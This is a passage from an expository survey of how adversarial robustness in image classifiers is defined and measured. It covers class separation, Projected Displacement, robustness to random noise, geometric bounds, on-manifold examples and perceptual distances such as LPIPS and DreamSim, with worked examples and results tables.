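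Yang and colleagues divide each distance by r and use the results as the classifier's scores, so a perturbation of size r can change any score by at most 1. They conclude that accuracy and robustness do not conflict in principle on data like these.

The rule requires knowing every input that can occur in each class. An engineer who has only the training images could use the nearest training image instead, but a new image may be closer to a training image of the wrong class. Every test image in CIFAR-10 is at least 0.220 from every training image of another class, but the nearest training image of its own class may be even further away.

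Yang and colleagues trained networks on the test images as well as the training images, to show that ordinary network designs can represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust. On CIFAR-10, one such network classified 100% of the test images correctly, and 99.99% under attack within the usual limit on perturbation size. Suitable weights therefore exist for those images, but the result doesn't show that training could find such weights without seeing the test images.

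### What a finite sample can show

The separation of a sample can be much larger than the separation of the distribution it came from. The two classes in the example with features A and B overlap, so their true separation is zero, but in a sample of 100 examples from each class, the smallest ℓ∞ distance between them is typically about 0.09. It falls to about 0.01 with 1,000 examples from each class and 0.001 with 10,000. A researcher with the smallest sample might conclude that some rule is always right and withstands perturbations of up to 0.045, but no rule for this distribution is right more than 98.7% of the time.

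Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements prove nothing about the whole distribution. They argue that even if the classes come close together in unlimited data, the close pairs are rare enough not to appear in the test sets. This makes it reasonable to expect that good results are possible on those test sets. Their claim is weaker than the one in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), which restates separation as a minimal distance between real-world objects of different classes. That paper also puts r at three to seven times the usual limit, although for three of the four collections this range is for the full separation, 2r.

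The separation between classes may have little to do with the classes themselves. In a control experiment by Yang and colleagues, giving the training images random labels reduced the smallest distance between differently labelled images from 0.737 to 0.231 on MNIST and from 0.212 to 0.125 on CIFAR-10. Both reduced distances are still more than twice the usual limit, so a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists on these training images even for meaningless labels. Random labels did remove the separation at the usual limit in SVHN, where the smallest distance was 0.012, and in the ImageNet subset, where duplicate images brought it to zero.

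In CIFAR-10, the nearest training image with a different label is 0.479 away on average under the true labels and 0.476 away under random ones. This small difference also suggests that ℓ∞ distance carries little information about what a photograph shows.

A robust classifier can be hard to learn even when the classes are truly separated. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) studies distributions on which some linear classifier makes no errors under attack. For one family of these distributions, the number of examples needed to learn a robust linear classifier grows in proportion to the number of values in each input, while the number needed for standard accuracy does not.

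### Projected Displacement

Half the smallest distance between images of different classes could serve as a perturbation limit set without human judgements of similarity. But the closest pair determines the limit for the whole dataset, and the limit is the same in every direction, whether the perturbation is random noise or a step towards another class.

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, propose a measure that depends on both the input and the direction. They call a direction unsafe at x if moving far enough along it reaches an input whose true class is different. Their measure, Projected Displacement, gives a perturbation δ the threat

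max over unsafe directions u of max(δ · u, 0) / g(x, u).

Here u has an ℓ2 length of 1, and δ · u, the projection of δ on u, is how far δ goes in that direction. The function g(x, u) is the distance from x to the boundary of its class along u.

Suppose there is only one unsafe direction, and the boundary is 5 units away along it. A perturbation of length 4 at an angle of 60 degrees to that direction has a projection of 4 × cos 60° = 2, so its threat is 2/5 = 0.4. It would have a threat of 4/5 = 0.8 if it pointed straight at the boundary. A perturbation of any length has zero threat if it is at right angles to the unsafe direction or points away from the boundary.

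When there are several unsafe directions, the threat is the highest ratio of projection to boundary distance among them. If a second boundary lies 2 units away at right angles to the first direction, the perturbation at 60 degrees may have a projection of 3.46 towards it, which would raise the threat from 0.4 to 3.46/2 = 1.73.

No perturbation with a threat of 1 or less can change the true class. If x + δ belongs to another class, then the direction of δ is unsafe and δ crosses the boundary in that direction, so its threat is above 1. This avoids a problem with fixed limits, which can be too large for one input and too small for another. Muthukumar and colleagues also prove that if a classifier fails under a perturbation with a threat of at most 1, it misclassifies some input, so a classifier that is correct on every input is also robust at every input under this limit.

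However, a threat above 1 does not mean that the class has changed. Suppose the boundary is a straight line 5 units away. Every direction that points even partly towards the line is unsafe, and a perturbation of length 10 parallel to the line has a threat of 1, although it moves the input no closer to the other class.

### Estimating the boundary from training examples

Calculating the threat exactly would require the true class of every possible input. Muthukumar and colleagues instead store 50 training images from each class and treat the direction from x to each stored image of another class as unsafe. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this gives 49,950 directions for every input. They assume that the boundary lies halfway to the stored image, so if x̃ is that image, its contribution to the threat is

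2 δ · (x̃ − x) / ‖x̃ − x‖₂²,

or zero if this is negative. Replacing x with a stored image of another class therefore always gives a threat of at least 2.

The halfway assumption can fail badly when a small change alters the class. Suppose turning 8 black pixels white closes the top of a handwritten 4 and makes it a 9. The closest stored 9 differs from the original 4 in 100 pixels, including those 8, and each is fully black in one image and fully white in the other. This stored 9 contributes a threat of only 2 × 8/100 = 0.16. Its contribution would exceed 1 only if it differed from the 4 in fewer than 16 pixels.

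### Results on ImageNet

To test the measure, Muthukumar and colleagues applied 30 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, compression and fog, to 5,000 ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity. They treated all of these corruptions as safe, meaning that they don't change an image's class. For unsafe perturbations, they used the differences between pairs of validation images from different classes. They compared Projected Displacement with ℓ∞ distance and with DreamSim, a neural network tuned to match people's judgements of similarity. They set each measure's threshold at about half its average value for unsafe perturbations, giving thresholds of 1 for Projected Displacement, 0.5 for ℓ∞ and 0.25 for DreamSim.

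Many of the safe corruptions were as large in ℓ∞ distance as the unsafe perturbations, so no ℓ∞ limit could separate the two groups. Both Projected Displacement and DreamSim allowed a limit that excluded the unsafe perturbations and included most of the corruptions. Their values for one photograph of a lionfish, with the corruptions at high severity, show where they agree and differ:

| Change to the image | ℓ∞ | Projected Displacement | DreamSim |
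|---|---|---|---|
| To another class | 0.90 | 3.30 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Defocus blur | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Brightness | 0.47 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 2.53 | 0.53 |

Noise scores low on Projected Displacement partly because a random direction among so many pixel values is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction. Snow scores high on both measures. Muthukumar and colleagues explain that severe weather effects and some digital ones remove most of the image's information.

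The high threat of some changes may also have a geometric explanation. Fading a photograph to a uniform grey has a threat of about 1 towards a stored image of another class that has the same contrast but an unrelated pattern, and close to 2 towards one that is nearly plain grey. Fading therefore counts as a move towards other classes, although a plain grey image belongs to none of them. This fits the scores of 1.87 for fog and 1.54 for reduced contrast on the lionfish.

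The threshold of 1 also excludes some changes that preserve the class. The conference version of the paper, *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, includes four alterations of a rose hip photograph, all with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255. Saturation has a threat of 0.38, noise 0.82, motion blur 1.30 and a change to another class 3.16. The motion-blurred picture still shows a rose hip, even though its threat is above 1.

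The ImageNet test is easy in an important respect, because each unsafe perturbation replaces the whole photograph with another. The test does not include small edits that change the class, like the strokes that turn a 4 into a 9. The main comparison also uses averages over 5,000 images, which can hide the measure's failures on individual images.

Muthukumar and colleagues then re-evaluated six classifiers from RobustBench. They compared accuracy under all perturbations within an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 with accuracy under those that also satisfied a limit on Projected Displacement:

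| Classifier | ℓ∞ limit only | Both limits |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 25% | 32% |
| Swin-B | 12% | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 10% | 19% |
| ConvNeXt-B-ConvStem | 9% | 19% |
| ViT-S-ConvStem | 5% | 13% |
| XCiT-L12 | 4% | 17% |

They interpret the higher accuracies as a sign that the second limit removes unsafe perturbations. But allowing fewer perturbations can never lower robust accuracy, so an increase would be expected whichever ones the limit removed. They also used a standard ℓ∞ attack and adjusted its results to fit the second limit. They acknowledge that an attack designed for the new measure would often give lower accuracies. The change in ranking is more informative, since XCiT-L12 moves from last place to fifth. The size of the second limit is unclear, because the paper uses the symbol ε for both limits and gives only one value, 16/255.

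### How far the measure is independent of human similarity

Calculating the basic version of Projected Displacement requires class labels, which people supplied, but no judgements of similarity. Human judgement also entered the evaluation, where Muthukumar and colleagues argue that severe noise and blur should receive a low threat because a person can still tell what the images show.

The projection also relies on ℓ2 distance between pixel values, so the threat depends on the encoding. In the two-feature example, an input might have A = 4 and B = 0.2, and a stored example of the other class might have A = −4 and B = −0.2. Lowering the input's B by 0.4 gives it a value typical of the other class and makes that class the more likely one. The threat is only 2 × 0.16/64.16 ≈ 0.005, because nearly all the distance between the two examples comes from A. Recording B in units a hundred times smaller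 raises the threat of the same change to about 1.92. Data-scaled distance would remove the dependence on units but not on non-linear re-encodings.

The threat of a perturbation also depends on how the classes are defined. ImageNet treats English foxhounds and Irish wolfhounds as separate classes, while the nine-class subset has a single class for dogs. Suppose a foxhound, a wolfhound and a fire engine lie on a line at 0, 2 and 10. Moving the foxhound image by 1 towards the others has a threat of 2 × 1/2 = 1 if the two breeds are separate classes. If they share a class, the same perturbation of the same image has a threat of 2 × 1/10 = 0.2. Merging classes can never reduce the separation of a dataset.

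A threat also depends on which examples the researcher stores. Adding examples can raise the threat but never lower it, because the formula takes the maximum over all of them. With the number fixed at 50 per class, a larger training set may change which images are stored, so the threat can rise or fall. The selection procedure starts from a randomly chosen image, so two researchers with the same data could calculate different threats.

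Muthukumar and colleagues also offer versions that use more information about the task. One counts only the pixels inside an automatically drawn outline of the main object. A change confined to the background of one photograph had a threat of 1.4 in the basic version and 0 in this one. Another version weights threat by how similar the classes are. Changes towards similar classes get a higher threat, so a classifier has to withstand fewer changes that make a foxhound resemble a wolfhound. The weights come from pixel distance, DreamSim and WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts compiled by people, so this version brings human judgements of similarity back into the definition.

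In its basic form, Projected Displacement measures how close a change brings an input to another class, as defined by the labelled data. It does not measure how noticeable the change is. Muthukumar and colleagues do not offer it as a replacement for perceptual distances or expect it to rank two changes that both preserve the class. For the lionfish image, brightening has nearly three times the threat of heavy noise, but the noise is the larger change under DreamSim.

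## The probability of error under noise and on realistic inputs

Under a fixed perturbation limit, a single damaging perturbation is enough to make an input count as an error, however unlikely it is to arise by chance. This is reasonable if an attacker is searching for that perturbation. If the disturbance is random, like camera sensor noise, the frequency of errors may matter more.

### Average error under random noise

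Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, replace the worst perturbation with an average over random ones. They measure the error rate under noise,

E[ P(f(x + δ) ≠ y) ],

where the probability is over perturbations δ drawn from a chosen distribution, and E is the average over inputs and labels. They assume that the perturbed input keeps its original label.

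Average and worst-case measures can rank classifiers differently. In the two-feature example, suppose random noise changes each of A and B by an amount between −0.2 and 0.2, with every amount equally likely:

| Rule | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under random noise | Accuracy under the worst perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of A | 84.1% | 84.1% | 82.9% |
| Sign of B | 97.7% | 90.0% | 50.0% |
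| Sign of S | 98.7% | 94.0% | 66.5% |

S is the best rule under noise, and A is the best under attack. An attacker always pushes B towards the wrong class, while noise pushes it towards the right class half the time.

Wang and colleagues describe a choice between two networks for diagnosing disease from scans. One withstands every allowed perturbation on 80% of scans but often misclassifies the rest under random noise. The other withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, but an attacker can fool it on more scans. They prefer the second network if the only disturbance is noise from the scanner.

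To train for this measure, an engineer only has to add fresh random noise to each training image. Wang and colleagues compared this with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Their mild noise changed raw pixel values by up to about 8/255, which was also the limit for attacks, and their heavy noise was about three times larger:

| Training | Unmodified images | Mild noise | Heavy noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
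| Ordinary | 92.9% | 89.4% | 57.6% | 0.0% |
| With mild noise | 92.2% | 92.4% | 76.0% | 0.2% |
| With heavy noise | 87.9% | 88.1% | 89.9% | 3.0% |
| Adversarial | 88.1% | 88.1% | 86.1% | 40.1% |

Training with noise gave almost no protection against attacks. Adversarial training helped against heavy noise, but the network trained for each level of noise did about four percentage points better, and adversarial training took about six times as long.

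Wang and colleagues also argue that robustness to noise carries over from training images to new ones better than robustness to attack does. Under attack, the adversarially trained network scored 67.3% on training images and 40.1% on test images, whereas the gaps under noise were at most about 8 points. This advantage shrinks as noise gets stronger. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.15, about eight times that of the mild noise above. The network scored 99.9% on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

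### Tolerating a small share of errors

An average error rate of 5% could mean that noise fools the classifier 5% of the time on every input, or every time on 5% of inputs. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, separate these cases by setting a tolerance ρ. They count an input as robust if at most a share ρ of random perturbations cause an error, and measure

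P[ P(f(x + δ) ≠ y) ≤ ρ ],

where the inner probability is over perturbations and the outer one is over inputs and labels. With a tolerance of 1%, the classifier in the first case is robust on no inputs and the one in the second case is robust on 95% of them. A tolerance of zero gives the worst case again, except that it ignores sets of perturbations with zero probability.

They trained networks to minimise the average loss over the most damaging share ρ of random perturbations. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the results were:

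| Training | Standard accuracy | Correct under at least 99% of random perturbations | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| For probabilistic robustness | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The third network is the best of these under random perturbations and the worst under attack. On MNIST, the paper's method and adversarial training scored 98.5% and 98.3% at a tolerance of 1%, but 26.0% and 94.5% under attack. Similar scores at a tolerance of 1% can therefore hide a large difference in robustness to attack.

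Robey and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting, the gap between probabilistic robustness and the best standard accuracy vanishes as the number of input values grows. Suppose two Gaussian classes have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, each class mean is 2 away from a flat boundary, and perturbations are drawn uniformly from those with an ℓ2 length of at most 1. The worst perturbation moves an input 1 closer to the boundary, which lowers accuracy from 97.7% to 84.1% however many values the input has. A random perturbation spreads its length over all directions. With two input values, 1% of perturbations move the input more than 0.93 towards the boundary, but with 3,072 values that distance is 0.04. Accuracy at a tolerance of 1% is therefore 85.7% with two values and 97.5% with 3,072.

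Robey and colleagues present this as an advantage, because robustness then requires giving up almost no accuracy. But for a linear classifier on such data, the measure also adds almost no information beyond standard accuracy, much as robust usefulness reduced to usefulness minus ε under data-scaled distance. It does add information for neural networks, as the ordinary network's fall from 94.4% to 79.2% shows. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of robustness, notes that few training methods aim at it and that comparisons with adversarial training have been limited.

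### From an error rate in noise to the nearest error

For a flat decision boundary, the error rate in Gaussian noise determines the smallest damaging perturbation exactly. Suppose an input is at an ℓ2 distance of d from the boundary, and each of its n values receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The classifier makes an error only if the noise moves the input more than d towards the boundary. The part of the noise that points in any one direction has a standard deviation of σ, however large n is. The error rate is therefore

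μ = 1 − Φ(d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

If σ is 0.1 and the error rate is 1%, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 away. The typical length of the noise is σ√n, which is 0.1 × 55.4 ≈ 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values. The noise causes an error only 1% of the time, even though a perturbation 24 times shorter always causes one if it points straight at the boundary. With only three input values, the typical length of the noise is 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error.

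Moving the nearest error further away requires a very large reduction in the error rate. Moving it from a distance of 0.23 to 0.5, the ℓ2 limit that Ilyas and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, would mean cutting the error rate in this noise from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3.5 million.

The boundary of a neural network is not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that an attack could find. Most images were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The largest deviation was in an adversarially trained network, whose errors were further away than predicted. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are about as close as one should expect for networks that make errors in noise.

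The agreement is weaker for individual images. For one photograph of a panda, the formula predicted an error towards the class "miniature poodle" at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. An attack that could choose any class found an error at only 0.024.

The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is a clearer exception. It seems to resist small ℓ∞ perturbations by rounding pixels towards black or white, which makes its boundary far from flat. In Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Robustness to small worst-case perturbations therefore does not guarantee robustness to larger random ones.

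### Errors close to almost every input

A weaker link between noise and distance holds for boundaries of any shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem in geometry, implies that if noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy images are within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given error rate, a region of errors with a flat boundary is the farthest from typical noisy images. With the numbers above, at least half of the noisy images are within 0.23 of an error.

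This result applies to noisy images but not to the clean image the noise was added to. Suppose a classifier makes an error only when the noise is longer than 5.71, which happens about 1% of the time in the CIFAR-10 example. The clean image is then 5.71 away from the nearest error, while a typical noisy image is only about 0.16 from one.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, prove a similar result for inputs that have received no noise. Their inputs are points on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, and the classifier must say which sphere a point is on. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

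Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n.

With 500 input values, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million gives only 0.23.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million such points and found no errors when they tested it on 20 million more. They then searched for errors only on the spheres, so that every candidate could occur as an input and had a certain true class. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was 0.18 away on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

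The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors. The spheres are 0.3 apart, so a perfect classifier can withstand perturbations of up to 0.15. One of the simpler networks became perfect after training on unlimited data. The proof also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in many dimensions. Photographs are not spread like this, so the bound may not hold for them.

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, avoid assumptions about the data by counting every possible digital image of a given size equally. They call a class "interesting" if it contains at least one image and at most half of all possible images. For images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, their theorem implies that an attacker can move more than 97% of the images in any interesting class to another class by changing at most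 584 of an image's 150,528 values. The proof treats two images as neighbours if they differ in a single value. Any set containing at most half of the images grows quickly when its neighbours are added, so most images in the set must be close to an image outside it.

The theorem counts every possible image equally, which also limits what it implies about photographs. Photographs are a negligible share of all possible images, nearly all of which look like random static. Most of the images that a classifier labels "frog" would be patterns no camera has ever recorded. A classifier could therefore be robust on almost every real photograph without contradicting the theorem.

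The theorem covers every classifier, so Dai and Gifford apply it to human vision. They imagine a person labelling images on a monitor while a computer stores each answer, so that the same image always gets the same label. If the person leaves static unlabelled, the labelled images make up at most half of all images. A small change could therefore turn most labelled images into unlabelled ones. Dai and Gifford relate this to line drawings, which alter few pixels but have a clear meaning. In their illustration, the outline of a parachute is recognisable over either a photograph or static.

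They conclude that a vision system aligned with human vision should not be robust to every small perturbation. The perturbations change few pixels but are plainly visible, so this conclusion suggests that a limit on the number of changed pixels cannot replace a judgement of meaning. It does not suggest that imperceptible changes fool people.

### Inputs that the data could produce

Another way to restrict perturbations is to allow only inputs that the data distribution could produce. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) calls the set of such inputs the manifold. It defines an on-manifold adversarial example as a perturbed input on this set that the classifier gets wrong, although the original label is still the most likely under the true distribution. Because the distribution determines the perturbed input's label, the definition doesn't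 need to assume that a small change preserves it.

To test this, Stutz and colleagues needed data whose manifold they knew, so they generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations and changes of scale and slant. A few numbers describe each image completely, so an attacker who changes only those numbers always gets another valid letter. Ordinary ℓ∞ attacks on the pixels instead moved images off the manifold, almost at right angles to it, and the valid letter closest to the perturbed image was nearly always the original.

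Stutz and colleagues then trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew, the error rate on test images and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed, except for adversarially trained networks. They conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, meaning accuracy on new inputs, because on-manifold adversarial examples are errors on inputs that could occur without an attack.

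Test error and robust accuracy on the data manifold depend on the same errors, but test error measures only how often they occur, while robust accuracy also depends on how close they are to data points. The network trained on spheres had an error rate too low to detect in 20 million samples, yet it had errors on the manifold close to typical points. The two measures are sure to agree only when the classifier makes no errors.

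Nobody knows the manifold for real images, so Stutz and colleagues approximated it with neural networks trained to generate images of each class. The approximation was fairly good for handwritten characters, worse for clothing and poor for faces, where many generated images were unrealistic. Training with on-manifold adversarial examples clearly improved test accuracy for the letters and the handwritten characters, but the benefit faded for clothing. It returned when the researchers replaced the generated images with shifted, rotated and rescaled versions of the real ones. That method requires knowing which changes leave the class the same.

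The restriction can also exclude nothing. In the two-feature example, the bell curves give every pair of values a positive probability density, so every perturbed input could occur. The same would be true of photographs if the camera added Gaussian noise to every pixel.

### Accuracy after the distribution changes

Some critics of Ilyas and colleagues argued that researchers should define robustness more broadly, as accuracy when the distribution of inputs changes. On this view, networks rely on superficial patterns that happen to predict the label in their training data, and adversarial examples are the worst case of this general problem. The critics pointed to networks that reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet images that had been filtered to keep only fine detail and looked plain grey to people.

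Ford and colleagues formalise one version of this idea as the probability of a correct answer on an image from a corrupted distribution, such as photographs with added blur. They tested CIFAR-10 networks on a benchmark of 15 corruptions at five levels of severity:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
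| Blur like that of frosted glass | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Most severe loss of contrast | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% |
| Most severe fog | 76.6% | 44.2% | 38.0% |

Adversarial training improves average performance but seriously harms performance under fog and low contrast. The critics reported a fall from 85.7% to 55.3% for fog, but that is the result for contrast, as *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) also reports. The fall for fog is about as large, so the mistake does not affect their argument.

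*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* suggests an explanation based on spatial frequency, or how quickly brightness varies across an image. Adversarial training and training with noise both make a network less sensitive to fine, high-frequency patterns and more sensitive to broad, low-frequency ones. Fog and loss of contrast mostly change the broad patterns.

In their reply to the critics, Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that researchers had usually blamed failures under noise on defects that better models would not have, but that useful non-robust features could also cause them. The two-feature example supports this point, because the sign of S is the most accurate rule possible on unmodified data, yet its accuracy falls from 98.7% to 94.0% under mild noise.

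### Who chooses the noise or the shift

Neither the classifier nor the original distribution determines which noise or new distribution to test. Wang and colleagues say the noise should reflect the perturbations "we wish to be robust to" and need not accurately model real disturbances. For example, they suggest rotations if turning an image should not matter. An engineer could instead measure the noise of a particular camera, and two engineers who did so should get similar results. Measured noise, like the measured limit of an attacker's device, would change with the units of the inputs, whereas a fixed noise range of 0.2 would not.

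Small details of a corrupted test set can affect accuracy more than the named corruption does. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on images with severe Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 57% when they added the noise themselves, but 10% on the published version of the same test, which the benchmark's creators had saved as compressed files. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

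The choice of corruptions can also decide which network appears most robust. In the CIFAR-10 results, the network trained with noise has the highest average, at 81.2%, but three of the 15 corruptions are kinds of noise. Without those three, its average falls to 79.4%, below the adversarially trained network (81.8%) and the ordinary one (80.7%).

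## Distances fitted to human judgements

A researcher who chooses a noise level or a pixel limit is often guessing which changes people would consider minor. Researchers can instead ask many people to compare images, then fit a distance to the answers.

### From comparisons to a distance

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, collected about 484,000 human comparisons of image patches. For each one, a person saw a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, compression and the output of image-processing programs.

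Their distance, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), compares the responses of a neural network to two patches:

1. Run both patches through a network already trained for another task, and record the activations in several layers. Each position in a layer has a list of activations.
2. Scale each list to a length of 1.
3. Subtract the second patch's list from the first's, multiply each entry by a weight, and add up the squares.
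4. Average the result over all positions in a layer, then add up the layers.

In the standard version, only the weights come from the human judgements. There are 1,472 of them for VGG, one of the networks tested.

Across six sets of test images, ℓ2 distance between pixels matched people's choices 63.2% of the time. Three image classifiers scored between 67.0% and 68.9% before being fitted to the judgements, and people agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. A program can score higher than people agree with one another. If four out of five people prefer one version, two people chosen at random agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, but a program that always picks the more popular version matches 80% of the answers.

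Fitting the weights raised agreement by only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points on the output of real image-processing programs, and retraining the whole network on the judgements did worse. Networks trained on unlabelled images, for example to solve jigsaw puzzles, did about as well as the classifiers. Networks with random weights did little better than pixel distance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that perceived similarity is a by-product of learning to predict important structure in the world. If so, human judgements of similarity are less arbitrary than the term "human-specified" implies, because networks that were not trained on those judgements partly reproduce them.

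A single distance may still be unable to match every judgement. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, and the answer depends on whether colour or shape matters at the time. They used small patches partly to keep the picture's meaning from affecting people's answers.

In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) wanted a distance that also reflects layout, pose and content. They used an image generator to make 100,000 sets of three related images, and asked people which of two images looked more like the third. They kept only the 20,019 sets on which at least six people had answered and all had agreed. DreamSim joins the outputs of three large vision networks into one long list of numbers for each image. The distance between two images is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists.

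They then adjusted the networks to make the image that people preferred at least 0.05 closer than the other, as far as possible. For example, if the preferred image is at a distance of 0.30 and the other is at 0.32, training continues to widen the gap. Agreement with people rose from 90.8% to 96.2%. These figures are much higher than those for LPIPS partly because the test excludes comparisons on which people disagreed.

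Training on these judgements improved agreement with the patch comparisons of Zhang and colleagues, but reduced agreement with a third collection in which the images differed by category. A distance can therefore get better at predicting which images look alike at a glance while getting worse at predicting which ones people group by category. Predicting these groupings also matters for robustness, because images that are close under the distance should belong to the same class.

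### Training within a perceptual limit

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, define the ideal set of allowed perturbations as all those that a person cannot see. Nobody can compute that set, so they approximate it with a limit on LPIPS. If φ(x) is the full list of scaled activations for image x, they allow a perturbation when

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε.

They use LPIPS without the fitted weights, so calculating the distance requires no human judgements of similarity.

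For a small perturbation δ, the change in the activations is approximately Jδ, where J contains the rate at which each activation changes with each pixel value. The squared distance is δᵀJᵀJδ, which has the same form as squared data-scaled distance with JᵀJ in place of Σ⁻¹. Unlike Σ, J differs from image to image. If g is the gradient of the classifier's loss, the small step that increases the loss most points along (JᵀJ)⁻¹g, which gives more weight to changes that barely affect the activations used to measure distance.

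Laidlaw and colleagues trained classifiers on perturbations within the LPIPS limit. They measured LPIPS either with the activations of the classifier in training or with those of AlexNet, a separate network. They then tested the classifiers on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. Five of the attacks were new to the perceptually trained classifiers: ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations, small warps, changes of colour, and changes to the numbers that JPEG compression stores. The fourth column of figures gives accuracy under the strongest attack limited by LPIPS, always measured with AlexNet:

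| Training | Unmodified images | ℓ∞ attack | All five attacks | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ perturbations | 81.7% | 55.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 perturbations | 75.3% | 46.1% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| LPIPS, own activations | 72.6% | 45.0% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

A classifier counts as correct on an image in the "all five" column only if it withstands every attack on that image. Perceptual training scores more than twice as high on this measure as the best of the other methods, although ℓ∞ training is still better against ℓ∞ attacks.

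The advantage is less clear on CIFAR-10. The classifier that measured LPIPS with AlexNet withstood all four test attacks on 27.8% of images, compared with 21.4% for a classifier trained directly on those attacks. But its standard accuracy was 71.6%, while the directly trained classifier's was 84.0%. The version that measured LPIPS with its own activations had a standard accuracy of 82.4% and withstood all four attacks on 21.9% of images, about the same as direct training, but took only a quarter of the time to train.

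The LPIPS column measures the kind of robustness that the method is designed to produce, and no classifier scores above 2.4% in that column. Perceptual training gives moderate protection against many kinds of change, but the classifiers are still far from robust under the perceptual definition.

Measuring distance with the classifier's own activations could also let a classifier improve its score by reacting more strongly to perturbations, because those perturbations would then count as larger and may no longer fall within the limit. Using AlexNet for every test prevents this.

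### Asking people about the perturbed images

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared LPIPS with human judgements. They showed participants a photograph and a perturbed version of it in random order, each for one second, separated by a quarter-second blank screen, and asked whether the two images were the same or different. They tested seven kinds of attack at three strengths each and collected about 14,000 answers for 2,800 pairs.

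An attack's average LPIPS distance, measured with AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of image pairs that people called different. Even an untrained network's activations matched people's answers better than ℓ2 distance did. The test included images from the attacks designed to exploit LPIPS, so it was harder than one with only ordinary distortions. However, the correlation is between averages for groups of images, so LPIPS could still be inaccurate for many individual ones.

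The answers also depend on how researchers run the test. When two images were identical, participants in this study called them different only 4.1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues had earlier used the same timing with image patches, after practice trials designed to make people expect about 40% of pairs to match. Their figures imply that people called at least 12% of the identical pairs different. The images and participants differed between the studies, so that expectation may not explain the gap. Still, anyone setting a threshold for "noticeable" has to allow for such false alarms.

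Participants in both studies judged whether two images were the same, so their answers concern similarity, not class. People may fail to notice a change that still influences which class they choose, as might have happened when Elsayed and colleagues showed participants perturbed images only briefly. A same-or-different test therefore cannot establish how often people still see the original class.

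### Attacks on the distance itself

LPIPS and DreamSim rely on neural networks, which small perturbations can fool. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, took 12,227 of the patch comparisons on which people had been unanimous. They perturbed the version that people preferred, trying to make a distance rank it behind the other. Common attacks could reverse the ranking under every distance tested, including LPIPS and older formulas that use no neural network. One of these attacks changes a single pixel. Perturbations computed for LPIPS also reversed rankings under other distances.

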